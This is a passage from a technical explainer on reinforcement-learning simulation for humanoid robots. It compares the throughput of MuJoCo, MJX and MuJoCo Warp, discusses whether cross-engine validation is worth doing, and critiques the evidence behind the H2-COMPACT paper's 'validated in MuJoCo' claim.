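| Ordinary processor | 8 | 8,296 |
| MJX | 8,192 | 7,574 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 8,192 | 377,642 |

The last two rows come from a single consumer graphics card. At these rates, a billion simulation steps would take about 33 hours with eight processes on a CPU and 44 minutes in MuJoCo Warp, not counting learning time. MJX did not help with this robot because at every step it evaluates all 502 pairs of shapes that might collide. When Al-Hafez and colleagues allowed only the feet to touch the floor, which leaves 14 pairs, MJX reached 71,557 steps per second.

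The current versions of mjlab, MuJoCo Playground and *LocoMuJoCo* all support MuJoCo Warp, so a team that trusts MuJoCo can train in it directly. This is one argument against routine cross-engine validation. Porting also takes days or weeks and can introduce new mistakes, and there is little proof that the test catches exploits or predicts success on hardware. That time might be better used for careful hardware trials.

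A good result in MuJoCo is weaker evidence if the policy was also trained there, because the policy may have learned to exploit MuJoCo's errors. A policy trained in Isaac Gym was never rewarded for exploiting them. One of the *LocoMuJoCo* policies trained for 153 million steps at 50 steps per second, which is about 35 days of simulated movement in which it could have found such errors. Calibration doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the motions that the team measured.

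In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez and colleagues show one policy performing a 43-second dance routine on a real AgiBot X2 Ultra. The run shows that a policy can transfer from MuJoCo to a robot without a second engine, but they report no success rate over repeated trials, so it is unclear how reliable the transfer is.

Speed justifies changing the training engine but not dropping the independent test. A team that moves its training from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo Warp can reverse the old order by testing in PhysX, which Isaac Lab 3.0 should make easier for robots it already supports. Whether the test is worth the effort still depends on how much damage a fall could do, but later policies for the same robot can reuse the port to the second engine.

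Ordinary MuJoCo is still useful for a more limited check. If a team speeds up training by simulating only foot contacts, the policy may learn to swing a hand through the robot's thigh. Running the policy in MuJoCo with all collisions switched on would reveal this, even though the engine is the same.

### Judging the claim "validated in MuJoCo"

The abstract of Bethala and colleagues' *H2-COMPACT* describes a walking policy trained in Isaac Gym and "validated in MuJoCo and on a real Unitree G1". The table lists the evidence a reader should look for to support such a claim and what this paper provides.

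| What to look for | In *H2-COMPACT* |
|---|---|
| Names and versions of both engines | Names Isaac Gym and MuJoCo, without versions |
| Port settings, such as time step, armature, friction and joint gains, and any parity tests | None reported for MuJoCo |
| Whether MuJoCo results influenced which policy the team kept | Not stated |
| Number and variety of episodes | Plots of 10 seconds under a constant load of 30 newtons; no episode count |
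| Failures, and the same trials in the training engine | A baseline policy fell; no failure count for the new policy and no matching Isaac Gym trials |
| Hardware results | Three people each carried a box with the robot ten times in each of two settings |

The MuJoCo test mainly compares the new policy with the baseline under load, although "validated" suggests a check of whether a policy depends on its training simulator. The new policy had trained with random forces of up to 15 newtons on each wrist. In MuJoCo it carried 30 newtons and followed its speed commands closely, while the baseline swayed and fell. This is some evidence that training with loads helps. The test doesn't measure how much either policy depends on Isaac Gym, because the paper doesn't report how they did there under the same load. If the two wrists shared the load equally, it was also at the upper limit of the range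 used in training.

The hardware trials are much stronger evidence. In 60 runs with boxes of up to 5 kilograms, the robot's speed differed from its human partner's by an average of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.165 when a blindfolded person took the robot's place. The paper gives averages but no count of falls or abandoned runs. It also doesn't report hardware results for the baseline, so readers can't tell whether the baseline would fall on the real robot as it did in MuJoCo.

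A reader can therefore accept that the policy worked on this G1 but give the MuJoCo result little weight. Running both policies in Isaac Gym under the same 30-newton load would have taken a few minutes and shown whether the baseline fell because of the load or the change of engine.
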